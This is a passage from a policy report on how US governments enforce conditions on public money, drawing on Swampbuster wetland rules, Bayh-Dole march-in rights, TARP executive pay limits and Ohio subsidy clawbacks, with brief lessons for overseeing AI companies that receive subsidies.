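CTM Holdings, an Iowa landowner, sued USDA in 2024 over nine acres that the department had classified as wetland before CTM bought them. CTM argued that Congress had no power to regulate such land and that the rule, known as Swampbuster, took its property without compensation. A federal court rejected both arguments on 29 May 2025, as the National Agricultural Law Center's *Federal Court Finds Swampbuster Constitutional* explains. The court held that CTM lacked standing because it had never asked USDA to review the classification. It also held that Congress may attach conditions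 to money it spends, and that CTM had accepted Swampbuster's condition by taking farm benefits.

CTM's lawyers promised to appeal, according to DTN's *Court Rules in Favor of Swampbuster* (2025), but the Iowa Environmental Council's *Clean Water, Sustainable Agriculture Groups Vow Continued Vigilance to Protect Wetlands* (2025) reports that they let the July deadline pass. DTN also reports that a farmers' union joined the case to defend the rule, a rare example of recipients defending a condition on their own money. The union spoke of its members' sense of responsibility rather than the commercial advantage that policy feedback theory suggests looking for.

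In another case, Arlen Foster, a South Dakota farmer, disputes how USDA applies the rule. He says a wet patch in one of his fields exists only because snow melts off a row of trees his father planted in 1936. USDA refused to review its classification of the patch, and the lower courts deferred to the department's reading of the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference and sent Foster's case back. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents Foster, lists the case as active.

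USDA has since given farmers more certainty through an interim rule announced in July 2026. Most wetland decisions made since November 1990 are now final if the farmer received notice and a right to appeal (USDA, 2026), and only the farmer can reopen them. A farmer can therefore ask for a review if USDA wrongly classified dry land as wetland, but can also drain a marsh wrongly classified as dry land and keep all federal benefits. It is fair to let people rely on official decisions, but errors will now tend to be corrected only when they hurt the farmer.

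### March-in rights

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, small businesses and non-profits keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the agency that paid for the research can "march in". It can require the owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. The Act gives four grounds:

- the owner or licensee is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use
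- the owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting health or safety needs
- they are not meeting a requirement for public use set by federal regulations
- they have broken the Act's rules on manufacturing in the United States.

No agency had used the power in more than 40 years when the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend reviewed it in 2025. Most of the well-known petitions went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which refused them all.

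| Product and year of decision | Complaint | NIH's main reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| CellPro's device for separating stem cells, 1997 | A rival's patents threatened to take the device off the market | The patent owner's licensee was developing its own device, and CellPro's remained available |
| Norvir, an HIV drug, 2004 | The maker had raised the price about fivefold | Patients could get the drug, and prices were a matter for Congress |
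| Fabrazyme, for a rare genetic disease, 2010 | A shortage | No other company could win approval in time to help |
| Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, 2023 | A much higher price than in other rich countries | The drug was widely available, and a long proceeding was unlikely to lower the price |

In December 2023 NIST proposed guidance that would have let agencies consider whether a product's price was reasonable when deciding whether to march in under the Bayh-Dole Act. Critics replied that the Act's drafters had specifically said price was not a ground for marching in, according to Mondaq's *Potential Changes to Enforcement Under the Bayh-Dole Act*. In March 2025 a coalition that defends the Act asked Donald Trump to reverse the proposal. His administration had not withdrawn it when the American Institute of Physics reported on the request later that year.

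The most serious threat to march in came during a wider conflict between the administration and Harvard, and had nothing to do with prices. On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the university's president. He accused Harvard of breaching the terms of its federal research funding, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). The patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, Higher Ed Dive reports.

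Lutnick threatened Harvard with two penalties in his letter. The department would use its march-in power to license Harvard's patents to others, and it would take ownership of inventions that Harvard had failed to report or claim on time, according to the law firm MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. An agency must normally warn the owner privately and try to settle the matter before starting a march-in proceeding. It must then state the facts behind its case and the field in which it wants to license the invention. Lutnick's letter skipped these steps, according to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*. The government does not appear to have completed a march-in against Harvard by early December 2026.

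### Can an unused power deter?

Defenders of march-in rights can argue that the power works as a threat, even when the government doesn't use it. An owner who risks losing an exclusive licence has a reason to develop an invention or settle with a petitioner. If every owner complied, the government would never need to march in, so zero uses would not prove that the power had failed.

This argument is fairly convincing for inventions that an owner might leave unused. It is weak for high prices, because NIH has told owners several times that it will not march in when patients can get the product. Deterrence is also hard to test, because most owners want to sell their inventions anyway.

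When a power has long gone unused, agencies also have no past decisions showing what counts as a breach, so a later official has more room to use the power selectively. Techdirt's *Trump Threatens Bayh‑Dole March‑In To Punish Harvard* points out that Trump's officials had declined to use march-in rights for COVID-19 treatments. Universities may therefore learn to fear a dispute with the administration more than a failure to make their inventions available.

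Some people now want the government to abandon the Bayh-Dole Act's approach and manage federal research like a venture fund. Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, calls that "a profoundly bad idea". The proposal resembles the Commerce Department's recent practice of asking chip companies for shares.

### Pay limits for rescued banks

The bank rescue is the clearest case of companies paying to escape a condition. In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which the Treasury used to buy shares in hundreds of banks. Banks generally had to wait three years before they could repay the money. In February 2009 Congress tightened the limits on executives' pay, which gave banks a stronger reason to leave the program, and in the same law abolished the three-year wait.

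The first four banks repaid within weeks. One of them cited "operating restrictions", according to HousingWire's *TARP Exodus Begins*. Nine of the largest financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, followed in June 2009, according to *Exiting TARP Repayments by the Largest Financial Institutions*, an audit by the programme's inspector general.

Regulators judged eight other large firms too weak to leave TARP so soon. In November they said those firms could leave if they raised at least $1 in new common shares for every $2 they repaid. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC objected, and regulators relaxed the rule within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules*. The inspector general found that the banks wanted to leave partly to avoid the pay limits. Of the three large banks that left in December, only Citigroup met the original requirement,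 The Hill's *TARP watchdog* reports. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner defended the early exits as a way to make banks raise private capital quickly. That was a reasonable aim, but the banks' eagerness to avoid the pay limits helped weaken a capital requirement that protected the financial system.

Statistical studies also link the exits to pay. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks with highly paid chief executives in 2008 were significantly more likely to repay in 2009, as were banks that were larger, healthier or able to raise private capital. Healthier banks often pay their executives more, so it is difficult to say how many banks would have stayed without the pay limits.

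Of 263 listed banks that the government had approved for TARP, 35 refused the money, according to a study described by Boston College. Refusal was more common where the chief executive's pay was higher. The banks that refused performed as well as those that accepted. The researchers reasonably conclude that the pay limits may have saved public money by deterring banks that did not need it.

Banks that repaid their rescue funds early kept the benefits after the conditions ended. Berger and Roman (2013) found that rescued banks gained market share and market power, and that these gains went mainly or entirely to those that repaid early.

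### When recipients have other sources of money

Suppose a company holds $10 billion of public money that costs it 5 percent a year, and private investors would charge 7 percent. Replacing the public money would cost an extra $200 million a year. The company will switch to private finance if it values freedom from the government's conditions at more than that. As private finance gets cheaper, the government has to impose lighter conditions to keep the company from switching.

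This sorting is useful for a rescue fund, because the money goes to those who need it, but it can be a serious flaw for oversight. The strongest companies leave first, and in AI these may well be the ones whose models most need checking. A government could make the duty outlast repayment, as the CHIPS Act's ten-year limit on expansion in China does. It could also attach the duty to something investors cannot supply, such as an export licence.

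The rescue also shows that a well-designed penalty can work on recipients that cannot leave. The Treasury could appoint directors to the board of any bank that missed six dividend payments to it. *The Carrot and the Stick* found that an unusual number of banks stopped at five missed payments. Where the Treasury appointed directors, the bank's performance improved and its chief executive's pay fell. Unlike march-in rights, this power had a precise trigger and the government used it, so bankers knew that a sixth missed payment would put them at risk.

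### Classifying the conditions

Mazzucato and Rodrik classify conditions by the behaviour they target, whether their terms are fixed or negotiable, how the state and the firm share risks and rewards, and how performance is measured. Pamilih, in a summary for Harvard's Kennedy School, notes that programmes also differ in who assesses performance. The table applies most of this scheme to the three programmes.

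| | Farm payments | Federal patents | Bank rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour targeted | Protecting soil and wetlands | Making inventions available | Restraining executives' pay |
| Terms | Fixed in outline, with a plan for each farm | Fixed, but vague | Fixed |
| Who judges a breach | Inspectors, then a committee of farmers | The agency that funded the research | The Treasury |
| Easiest way out | A waiver | Waiting for the agency to refuse the petition | Repaying the money |

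In all three programmes, Congress wrote the main condition into law and never repealed it outright. The conditions weakened mostly because officials did not enforce them or recipients found a legal way out. Mazzucato and Rodrik's scheme is useful for designing a condition, but who can excuse a breach explains more about these cases. Farmers' neighbours had reasons to be lenient, and so did research agencies that depend on good relations with universities.

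### How often governments recover subsidies

US states give companies grants, loans and tax breaks in return for promises to create jobs, and many states can reclaim the money if the companies do not create them. Ohio publishes unusually detailed reviews of these deals. The figures below come from WYSO's *Ohio Attorney General Adjusts Report on Business Incentives* (2012), Bricker's *Ohio Attorney General reports 78.3% compliance rate for 2016 economic development incentives*, the Associated Press (2020) and WHIO (2025).

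| Ohio awards reviewed | Share that kept their promises |
|---|---|
| Several kinds, 2005–2010 | 59% (199 of 337) |
| Several kinds, 2016 | 78% (213 of 272) |
| Loans that closed in 2018 | About half |
| Job creation tax credits, 2025 review | 35% (19 of 55) |

The reviews show that broken promises are common, though they cover different kinds of award and so do not show a trend. They probably understate the problem, because agencies sometimes loosen requirements later, which makes recipients compliant. In 2020 the state's attorney general complained that an agency had done this by reducing or removing the job requirements on some road-building grants. The Commerce Department did much the same for Intel when it changed its definition of a completed project.

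States recover money much less often than companies fail to meet their commitments. Since 2021, Ohio's auditor has had to review the awards each year and send the findings to the attorney general, who considers whether to reclaim money. The 2025 review found that the state had taken no action against many of the companies that had fallen short. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, reached a similar conclusion nationally in 2012. Its director, Greg LeRoy, told The American Prospect that states do not vigorously enforce their repayment agreements, and that some officials find clawbacks difficult because they are so supportive of business. There appears to be no national figure for the share of money recovered.

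The McCombs School of Business' *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching* describes a study of state laws on reporting subsidies. Where officials had to report subsidies within government, states spent up to $8,100 less for each new local job. Laws requiring publication had little effect, partly because governments switched to incentives the laws did not cover or posted outdated information. An agency that attaches safety audits to AI subsidies would therefore do well to publish the results and also send them to the officials who approve the next payment.
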